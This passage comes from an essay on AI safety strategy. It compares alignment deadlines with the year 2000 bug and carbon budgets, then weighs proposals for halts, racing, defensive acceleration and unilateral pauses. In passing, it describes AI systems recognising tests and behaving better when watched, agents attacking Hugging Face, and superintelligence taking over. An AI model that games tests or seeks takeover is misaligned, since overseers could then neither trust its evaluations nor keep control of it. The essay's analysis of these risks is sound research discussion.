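The comparison with Italy is also weaker than it looks, because Italy did prepare. Thomas quotes figures from an international coordination centre that divided each country's Y2K spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough guide to how much technology it had. The United States spent $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Since Italy spent about half as much per line as the United States, its experience is evidence that a cheaper programme was enough, not that no programme was needed.

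American politicians defended the spending by pointing to private firms. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that Congressman Stephen Horn argued that boards of directors would never have let their companies squander hundreds of millions of dollars. Quiggin's account of incentives is a good reply. A manager who spent too little and suffered a breakdown could expect blame and probably a lawsuit, while one who spent too much could credit the spending for the lack of trouble. Private firms may therefore have overspent for the same reasons as governments.

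Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that the research company IDC put the worldwide cost of exaggerating the year 2000 problem at $70 billion. The same IDC project estimated total spending at $320 billion, so a little over a fifth would have been wasted. The chairman of New Zealand's Y2K commission rejected the $70 billion estimate because it relied on comparisons with countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended less on computers.

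People can also disagree about whether to judge the spending by what was known at the time or by what happened. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines, to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested 0.001%. Suppose checking a device costs $100 and its failure would cost $10,000. If 2% of devices will fail, the expected loss from each is $200, and checking them is worthwhile. If only 0.001% will fail, the expected loss is ten cents, so a check that was worthwhile in early 1999 could have stopped being so by the end of the year.

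Quiggin argues that people should have changed their minds sooner. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. By the middle of 1999, many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year, and no critical system had failed. He inferred that none would fail in 2000 either. His method was good, but the absence of early failures does not make the expected number of later ones exactly zero.

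Tests had shown some critical systems failing, so the case for repairing them is strong, and Quiggin accepts it. His criticism is much more persuasive for everything else. In a later essay, he recalls that the government body whose board he sat on received advice to check whether its microwave ovens were compliant (Quiggin, in *Y2K*).

If advanced AI arrives and nothing terrible happens, people may have the same argument about alignment research. It could be even harder to settle, because people could compare what happened in Italy and the United States on 1 January 2000, but nobody could compare a world that prepared for superintelligence with one that did not.

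### What made the deadline workable

Everyone knew when the year 2000 deadline would arrive, so nobody could put off the work by arguing that it might be decades away, and managers could plan backwards from the date. GAO wanted agencies to finish their repairs by mid-1998 to leave enough time for tests.

Programmers also knew what they were looking for. A large organisation might have millions of lines of code to search, but each fault was a date that some program stored or calculated wrongly. People could therefore write tools to find the faults, and adding more programmers helped. Alignment may require serial research, which extra staff would not speed up.

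Most importantly, testers could reproduce the conditions of 1 January 2000 in advance by setting a program's clock to that date. They could also simulate the date with software, which ESJ's *The Need for Year 2000 Testing* (1999) recommends as simpler than resetting the clock. Ordinary accounting software does not recognize a test and behave better because of it. An AI might, because a safe test cannot give it a real opportunity to take over.

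A system that passed its own tests could still fail when it received bad data from another, so GAO told agencies to test connected systems together. Some repairs also caused new faults. In one of Thomas's examples, a mistaken fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

Mistakes like this were tolerable because most failures were small, separate and repairable. They also came at different times, so people could learn from them. At the end of 1996 an aluminium plant shut down because its software did not allow for the 366th day of a leap year. The operators of a sister plant in Tasmania, which used the same software, heard about it in time to override the system by hand. An organisation could leave a tenth of its errors to fix in January and still have a successful programme. According to the deadline argument, people could not treat a misaligned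 superintelligence this way.

### A limit on a quantity

Quiggin contrasts the year 2000 bug with climate change. Governments spent enormous sums on the bug with almost no peer-reviewed research into how serious it was, but they have not acted vigorously on the climate despite decades of research. The bug's known date may partly explain the difference. A manager who ignored the bug would have to answer for it within weeks of the New Year, but a government that emits too much carbon dioxide this year can hope to make up for it later.

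The planet's warming is roughly proportional to the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. A tonne emitted in 1970 contributes about as much to today's warming as a tonne emitted in 2010, because much of the gas stays in the air for centuries. A limit on temperature therefore implies a limit on total emissions, and scientists call what is left of it the remaining carbon budget. A standard way to calculate it is

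*B* = (*T*_limit − *T*_now − *T*_other − *T*_late) / *k* − *F*.

The terms are:

- *B*, the remaining budget, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide;
- *T*_limit, the highest warming that people are willing to allow, measured from pre-industrial times;
- *T*_now, the warming that people have caused so far;
- *T*_other, the further warming expected from everything except carbon dioxide, such as methane;
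- *T*_late, any warming that would still follow after carbon dioxide emissions stopped, which the best estimates put near zero;
- *k*, the warming caused by each billion tonnes of carbon dioxide;
- *F*, an allowance for natural releases that the other terms leave out, such as gas from thawing permafrost.

The part in brackets is the further warming that carbon dioxide may cause. Suppose that this is 0.2 °C and that *F* is zero. The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives a best estimate for *k* of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. The budget is then 0.2/0.45 × 1,000, or about 444 billion tonnes. At 42 billion tonnes a year, close to the present rate, it would last 10.6 years. At half that rate it would last 21 years. If emissions fell to zero before then, it would never run out. The date when the budget runs out is therefore endogenous, meaning that it depends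 on people's choices, although they don't control the size of the budget once they have chosen a limit.

The actual budget for 1.5 °C is much smaller. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries agreed to keep warming "well below" 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C (RenewEconomy, *Climate scientists warn of record rate of global warming*). Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* puts the remaining budget for an even chance of staying under 1.5 °C at around 130 billion tonnes, counted from the start of 2026 according to EU Reporter. People emitted 42.2 billion tonnes in 2025, including 4.1 billion from land-use change. At that rate the budget would last 3.1 years, until early 2029.

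If emissions instead fell by the same amount every year, people could stay within the budget by reaching zero in about 6.2 years (2 × 130/42.2). They would have to cut nearly 7 billion tonnes each year, close to the 6 billion that Climate Change Tracker recommends. If they waited a year before starting, the time left to reach zero would be two years shorter, about 4.2 years, and they would need to cut about 10 billion tonnes a year. Emissions from fossil fuels are still rising, and reached a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025.

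### What happens when a climate deadline passes

In 2018 the IPCC reported that keeping warming to 1.5 °C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by nearly half between 2010 and 2030. Journalists and campaigners turned this into a warning that people had twelve years to save the planet. The social scientist Shinichiro Asayama and his colleagues objected in "Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous" (2019) and urged the IPCC to challenge the idea openly. Each further bit of warming does more harm, with no sudden jump in 2030 or at 1.5 °C. The researchers feared that a fixed deadline would create a sense of emergency that could justify drastic measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, and that people would become cynical or give up hope if the deadline passed without catastrophe.

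The world is now close to passing the Paris limit of 1.5 °C of long-term warming. Climate Change Tracker's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* reported that the average temperature in 2024 was more than 1.5 °C above its pre-industrial level. One hot year does not break the limit, however, and human activity accounted for only 1.36 °C of the warming. Natural variation, including the Pacific warming known as El Niño, helped to explain the rest. That edition expected long-term warming to reach 1.5 °C in around five years unless countries acted immediately. People could have postponed that date over the next year but did not, and Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) gave human-caused warming as 1.37 °C and the time left as about four years.

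In October 2025 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, conceded that the world would exceed 1.5 °C within a few years, and called for the overshoot to be as small and brief as possible. His response fits Asayama's point that there is no cliff edge. Holding warming to 1.6 °C would be much better than letting it reach 2 °C. People could also lower the temperature later by removing carbon dioxide from the air, though they could not bring back extinct species. It is harder to tell whether the deadline made people cynical, because emissions have kept rising but were also rising before anyone talked about a twelve-year deadline.

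This criticism applies only partly to alignment. If somebody announces that AI will become uncontrollable by a certain year and it does not, people may take later warnings less seriously, even if the danger is real and only the date was wrong. The fear of drastic measures also applies, because someone who believes that everyone will otherwise die can justify almost anything. But the point about cliff edges depends on whether AI has a real threshold. Governments chose 1.5 °C as a limit and could have chosen 1.4 °C or 1.6 °C. If there is a level of ability at which AI could take over the world, nobody chose it, and being slightly past it might be as bad as being far past it.

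### Comparing them with alignment

| | Year 2000 bug | Carbon budget | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the date? | The calendar | Everyone who emits carbon dioxide | Mostly the leading developers and their governments |
| Do people know the fault? | Yes, two-digit years | Yes, greenhouse gases | Only in part |
| Can they test in advance? | Yes, by moving clocks forward | In part, by checking climate models against past warming | In part, on AIs too weak to take over |
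| Does the damage come by degrees? | Yes, as many separate failures | Mostly, though some ice sheets and forests may collapse past a certain point | Disputed |
| Can people reverse it? | Usually within hours or days | Slowly, and some losses are permanent | Not after a takeover, on the deadline argument |

The psychologist Steven Pinker brought up the year 2000 bug in the chapter of *Enlightenment Now* (2018) where he dismisses fears of an AI takeover. He grants that one panic does not make every warning of technological catastrophe false, but thinks it shows how easily people believe them. That is a reason to ask for evidence, and sceptics of the bug had some by mid-1999. Comparable evidence for AI would be a record of capable systems passing up real opportunities to do harm, but agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 when they had such an opportunity. Thomas complains that people also use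 the bug to dismiss warnings about the climate. He thinks they have learned the wrong lesson, because the repairs were a large part of why the worst predictions did not come true.

In a May 2023 interview with Reuters, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said AI might be a more urgent threat than climate change. He added that the remedy for climate change is obvious, to stop burning carbon, but that it was not at all clear what people should do about AI. Supporters of a halt might consider it just as obvious that people should stop building more powerful systems. That would postpone the threshold without teaching anyone how to align a system that passes it, whereas ending carbon dioxide emissions would roughly stop the warming they cause and so solve most of the problem.

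The budget calculation doesn't carry over well either. Developers can add up the computing power they use, as countries add up their emissions, and a treaty could limit the total. But nobody has an equivalent of *k* for converting computing power into danger. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whenever people emit it, whereas better algorithms let developers get more ability from the same computing power each year. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore protect less over time. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI proposes, would track ability more directly, as a thermometer tracks warming, but outsiders cannot yet check the measurements.

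Partial cooperation also affects the two dates differently. If a country responsible for 1% of emissions stopped emitting now, the 130 billion tonnes would last about 11 days longer. That is a small delay, but every country's cuts count in proportion to their size because the budget depends on total emissions. The arrival date of dangerous AI depends instead on whichever developer builds it first. In the earlier example with three developers, the two behind the leader could both stop work for a year without delaying the threshold.

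## Why do people who accept the argument recommend opposite strategies?

If the first developer to reach the threshold sets the deadline, people who accept the argument have to decide what to do about that developer. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop it. Aschenbrenner wanted it to be American, well ahead of its rivals, and willing to slow down near the threshold. Others would first strengthen the world's defences or the abilities of alignment researchers. They can all agree that alignment must be solved before the threshold, but their advice differs because they make different assumptions about how hard alignment is, whether anyone can make other developers stop, how long a lead lasts, and whether safety research needs the most advanced systems.

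### Stop until alignment is solved

The best-known statement of MIRI's position is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. "It" is superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI until it succeeds at tasks, as developers do, gives it preferences nobody chose. They expect a superintelligence to pursue those preferences at humanity's expense and to win any conflict.

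The case for a halt also assumes that no company can gain enough time to solve alignment by itself, that governments can find and stop dangerous projects, and that researchers can learn what they need without building stronger systems. MIRI's treaty proposals address the second assumption. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which few companies can make, and large data centres are hard to hide. The book suggests making it illegal to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. MIRI's draft treaty, published the same year as the book, would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 took. It would also restrict research on better algorithms, because these make it possible to train more capable models on the same chips. Yudkowsky and Soares think governments must be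 ready to destroy a data centre that violates the treaty, even at the risk of war.

Barnett and Scher compare a halt with three other futures. They rate the halt as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and as moderate risk for locking in something harmful, such as a lasting world dictatorship. They rate a race led by the US government as high risk in every category except misuse. They also concede that a halt is hard to implement and is not a complete strategy, since it gives researchers time but no plan for using it.

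The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a less drastic version in detail. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, it would go like this:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop developing new models, while people go on using existing ones.
2. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development.
3. From 2030 to 2035 the consortium lets AI become as capable as top human experts, but no more.
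4. From 2035 to 2039 it keeps that limit while researchers learn to train honest, altruistic AI and to verify the result.
5. From 2040 it relaxes the limit and allows superintelligence.

In their announcement of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend a plan that makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so nobody has a lead to protect or abuse. They call it the "least bad plan" they know of and stress that it is not a prediction.

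The plan's obvious weakness is that governments may never agree to it. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Barnett and Scher's proposed Off Switch would be ready if the politics changed, but it wouldn't help if AI reached the threshold first.

Some people would oppose a halt even if governments agreed to one. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably mean an "AI winter", because the investment behind AI progress would be hard to restart, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The economic argument is weaker against *AI 2040*, in which AI does about 85% of all work by 2035 under the agreed limit. Semafor also points out that existing models could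 support years of growth as companies build more data centres. But the objection still applies to a strict halt, and people who expect superintelligence to save their lives have more to lose from one.

### Lead the race and spend the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner thought the danger was a reason to go faster until nearly the end. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he argued that AI might plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and that it could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. He expected the US government to take charge. He wanted AI companies to protect their models from theft, because a rival who stole one would wipe out America's lead. He thought a lead of one or two years, rather than one or two months, would matter a great deal because it would let America spend extra months on alignment during the takeoff.

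This strategy assumes that nobody can stop the other competitors in time, and that the leader will still be ahead when it matters and will then give up some of its advantage. It also assumes that researchers can solve alignment in the extra time this provides, probably with a lot of help from AI. At best, the first superintelligence would belong to the most careful developer.

Anthropic has given two main reasons for working at the frontier. One, from its 2023 statement "Core Views on AI Safety", is that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models. The other is a "race to the top", its term for setting an example of responsible practice that competitors feel pressure to follow. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says he asks recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they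 turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but replies that Anthropic could set an example from second place. He also thinks Anthropic's practices fall far short of what superintelligence requires.

There is some evidence that Anthropic will give up part of a lead. Tech Trenches reports that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that Amodei thinks this probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But that was a delayed product release, and the strategy requires the company to hold back when a rival could overtake it for good.

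People close to the industry don't expect the leading company to have much of a lead, or to give up much of it for safety. Kokotajlo asked about a hundred people at a talk, some 40% of whom worked at frontier AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its AI research. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the typical answer was three months, and the audience expected the company to give up a third of that, or one month, for safety. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic will have less than a month in total. CA23 acknowledges that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices and that its commercial success gives it influence over policy, but still calls the strategy deeply flawed. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, writes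 that OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A leading company with such a rule might relax its requirements just as its lead ran out.

One answer is that a month of work just before the deadline could be worth years of earlier work, because researchers would have nearly superintelligent assistants. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested in a forum comment that people ask whether 10,000 copies of an advanced AI would solve alignment if they worked for a "subjective century". To fit a century of thought into one month, each copy would have to think 1,200 times as fast as a person. At ten times human speed, the copies would together do more than 8,000 years of work in the month, but each would do only ten months of it. Relying on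 these assistants would therefore work much better if researchers can divide alignment into parallel tasks than if each step depends on the one before.

### Speed up safety and defence

Companies and governments could also change the order in which technologies arrive without stopping anyone or winning a race. Bostrom recommended this approach, known as differential development. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version called "defensive acceleration" in 2023. He wanted more investment in technologies that make attacks harder, such as secure software, early detection of new viruses, and better air filtering in buildings.

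One strategy is to develop protections faster than dangerous capabilities. In alignment research, this means moving money, researchers and computing power from capability work to safety work. The strategy assumes that the two are separable enough for safety to advance without capability, and that defenders can keep up with attackers. At best, the world would already have the protections it needed when AI reached the threshold, no matter who built that AI first.

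Ramez Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, would go further and give as many people as possible access to powerful AI, so that defenders could secure their own systems and competing AIs could check one another. But Naam does not accept the deadline argument. He says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. His proposal is mainly meant to defend against people who misuse AI or try to monopolise it.

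Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some technologies, particularly biological weapons, seem much easier to attack with than to defend against. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works, while defenders have to protect billions of people from all of them. Better air filtering partly answers this concern because it works even against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet, but it wouldn't stop a superintelligence that took over by other means. As a fallback against that danger, Buterin proposed in 2025 that AI hardware be built so governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Someone who accepts the whole deadline argument may therefore need both differential development and a way to stop AI development.

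### Make the researchers smarter first

If today's researchers are not clever enough to align a superintelligence, people could try to produce cleverer researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares have both supported research on enhancing human intelligence. This strategy assumes that alignment is possible but extremely hard, and that governments can hold back AI for as long as enhancement takes.

That could be a long time. One method is to create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and implant the one with the best genetic score. In 2014 Shulman and Bostrom estimated the gain, assuming a test that measured the relevant genes perfectly. The inherited part of intelligence would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos would be on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points. Real tests are much less accurate,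 and in 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the gain at about 2.5 points. A child born in 2027 would also be only 13 when the limit in *AI 2040* was relaxed. Enhancing adults would be faster, but nobody has shown that a drug, implant or gene therapy can turn an ordinary researcher into a brilliant one.

Recent forecasts make the delay look even more serious. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* in November 2026 that Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has an intelligence explosion in 2027. Supporters of enhancement can reply that this is why they also want a halt. Enhancement will come too late if the halt fails, but if it holds for decades, even modest gains could be useful, and enhanced researchers could develop better methods of enhancement. Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner once the halt ends, so they would need to make more progress on alignment than on capability.

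A long halt might be worthwhile even if nobody became smarter. Dai argues in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that several problems besides an AI takeover will probably take decades to solve. People may have to understand consciousness to treat AI systems well, and may have to work out how philosophical reasoning succeeds to defend themselves against AI manipulation. Dai also fears that advanced AI may naturally concentrate power in ways that have no good solution.

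### Where the strategies part

Supporters of each strategy tend to give the following answers.

| Strategy | How hard is alignment? | Can others be made to stop? | Does a lead last? | Does safety work need frontier systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Too hard to solve during a race | Yes, by treaty and inspection | Not long enough | No, or existing ones are enough |
| Lead, then slow down | Hard, but solvable in months with AI help | Not in time | Yes, and the leader will use it | Yes |
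| Speed up safety and defence | Solvable if it gets more effort | Perhaps, as a fallback | It doesn't matter much | For some of the work |
| Enhance people first | Too hard for today's researchers | Yes, for decades | Not long enough | Mostly no |

Changing one answer can be enough to change someone's strategy. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard might still join the leading company if they are certain that nobody can stop the other companies, because a poor chance is better than none. Amodei moved from leading towards pacing in 2026 partly because he decided that researchers already have plenty to study in current models.

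### Alexander and Mowshowitz on stopping alone

For most of 2026, Alexander argued with people who thought a pause was impossible. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, he complained that opponents kept falsely claiming that any pause would have to be unilateral. *Open Thread 424* had advertised a protest in March that asked companies to promise to stop if every other company did. The thread noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already informally agreed to something like this.

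On 31 October he turned to people on his own side who did want companies to stop unilaterally. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, groups the AI Futures Project's various plans into two:

- **Plan A** is a global pause, preferably for decades, in which people work on alignment or human intelligence amplification, or try to make the pause permanent.
- **Plan C** is the best course if there is no global pause. The leading companies that take alignment seriously pause together, for as long as their joint lead over the first careless company lasts. They use that time for alignment research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence, then release a superintelligence just before the careless company can.

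Alexander prefers Plan A and calls Plan C dangerous, but he opposes "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). SURA holds that careful companies must stop whether or not others do, their employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and careful countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if their rivals continue. He thinks this could ruin Plan C without making Plan A any more likely. Plan C needs careful companies with large leads and good alignment teams, and SURA would have those companies give up their leads and those teams quit. In the earlier example with three developers, if only the leader stopped forever, the threshold would arrive three months later with the next developer in front, which would be a bad trade if the leader was the only careful one.

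How bad this would be depends on how likely Plan C was to succeed. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would end well 90% of the time. Suppose also that a campaign for unilateral stopping raises the chance of a global pause to 15% but may reduce Plan C's chance of success by a tenth.

| If Plan C would succeed | Good outcome without the campaign | With it, if it damages Plan C | With it, if Plan C is unharmed |
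|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 72% | 67% | 73% |
| 10% of the time | 18% | 21% | 22% |

With these invented numbers, a campaign that damages Plan C does more good than harm only if Plan C would succeed less than a third of the time. Alexander expects it to succeed more often than that. In an exchange quoted by Mowshowitz, he puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and says a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

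Mowshowitz published his reply on 2 November. He agrees with Alexander that Plan A would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on Plan C, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that the world as a whole should support Plan A while preparing for Plan C, though he doesn't think every person or group has to do both. But he doubts that the two plans conflict as much in practice as Alexander believes. Plan C would fail if every careful company and employee followed SURA to the letter, but Mowshowitz expects that one more resignation or call to stop, if done reasonably, would probably help both plans. He thinks people who quit a leading company and explain why obviously help to raise awareness. He also denies Alexander's claim that SURA has become the consensus among people worried about AI, and says that only a minority hold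 even a weak version of it.

He is also much less sure that Plan C would work. Like Alexander, he thinks success would probably mean combining temporary fixes until AI can take over the alignment research. But nobody knows whether that is possible, and he thinks today's companies would very likely carry it out badly. Even if they aligned a superintelligence, people might have no good plan for what to do with it. He considers a 90% chance of doom a reasonable estimate, though he isn't convinced of it.

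Part of the disagreement is moral. Mowshowitz thinks building something that might kill everyone is wrong, and that anyone who does so needs a very good reason. He rejects the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway, though he accepts that the benefits could be large enough to justify it. The calculation above leaves out this objection because it includes only outcomes. Someone who thinks taking part in the race is wrong could refuse even if Alexander were right about the odds.

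In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its capability research on its own terms, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes the research if this does not lead others to pause. Its alignment teams stay together, and it loses only part of its lead.

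Suppose such a pause uses up one month of lead, which would have raised the chance of survival by 2 percentage points if saved for the end. If other companies join, the chance of survival rises by 20 points. The pause is worthwhile if they are more than 2/22, or about 9%, likely to join. Alexander could object that the last month of a lead is worth far more than this, because that is when AI helps most with alignment. Irving also argues that companies may find it easier to stop than to promise to stop if others do. To keep the promise, a company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had paused, and he doubts that companies are used to acting on such evidence.

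### Does talk of a deadline feed the race?

On 28 November, Buterin (2026) criticised Plan C on different grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA*, comparing it with a far more nationalistic proposal from an American technology entrepreneur. He finds Alexander's tone much wiser but thinks the two plans amount to the same argument: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it before the bad guys do.

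Buterin's objection uses an idea from one of Alexander's own essays. Some methods, such as honest argument, work better for people who are right, while others, such as violence, work equally well for anyone. He thinks racing, like violence, works equally well for anyone. Suppose two companies each believe that they are careful and the other is not. Under Plan C, each tries to widen its lead, so both speed up and neither gets further ahead. The deadline makes this worse, because a company that believes catastrophe will follow if the wrong people finish first can use that belief to justify almost anything.

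*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Ben Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply. He wants everyone to agree to a pause or, failing that, the careful companies to agree among themselves. He accepts that they might not manage it, but he doesn't think the better side should give up if bargaining fails. He wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

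Pace answers with an analogy in which drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first and restore democracy later. He thinks the government should arrest both groups. His analogy fits AI better than Alexander's examples in one important way, because a careful company that builds a superintelligence may lose control of it, whereas a Ukrainian soldier doesn't make Ukraine more likely to destroy itself by accident. Alexander's examples fit better in another way, because a careful company cannot call on a government that will arrest its rivals. If governments became willing to do that, Alexander would want them to use that power to enforce Plan A.

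History somewhat supports the charge that warnings about AI have sped it up. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety also founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's closest competitors. But Altman may have been partly joking at Yudkowsky's expense, and AI had become so profitable by then that other companies would have entered the race anyway.

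The premises of the deadline argument require alignment to come before the threshold, but they do not by themselves justify racing. To justify it, a company must also assume that others will certainly continue and that it is safer than they are. Yudkowsky accepts the same premises and wants everyone to stop, and Amodei now cites the danger as a reason for all the companies to slow down together.
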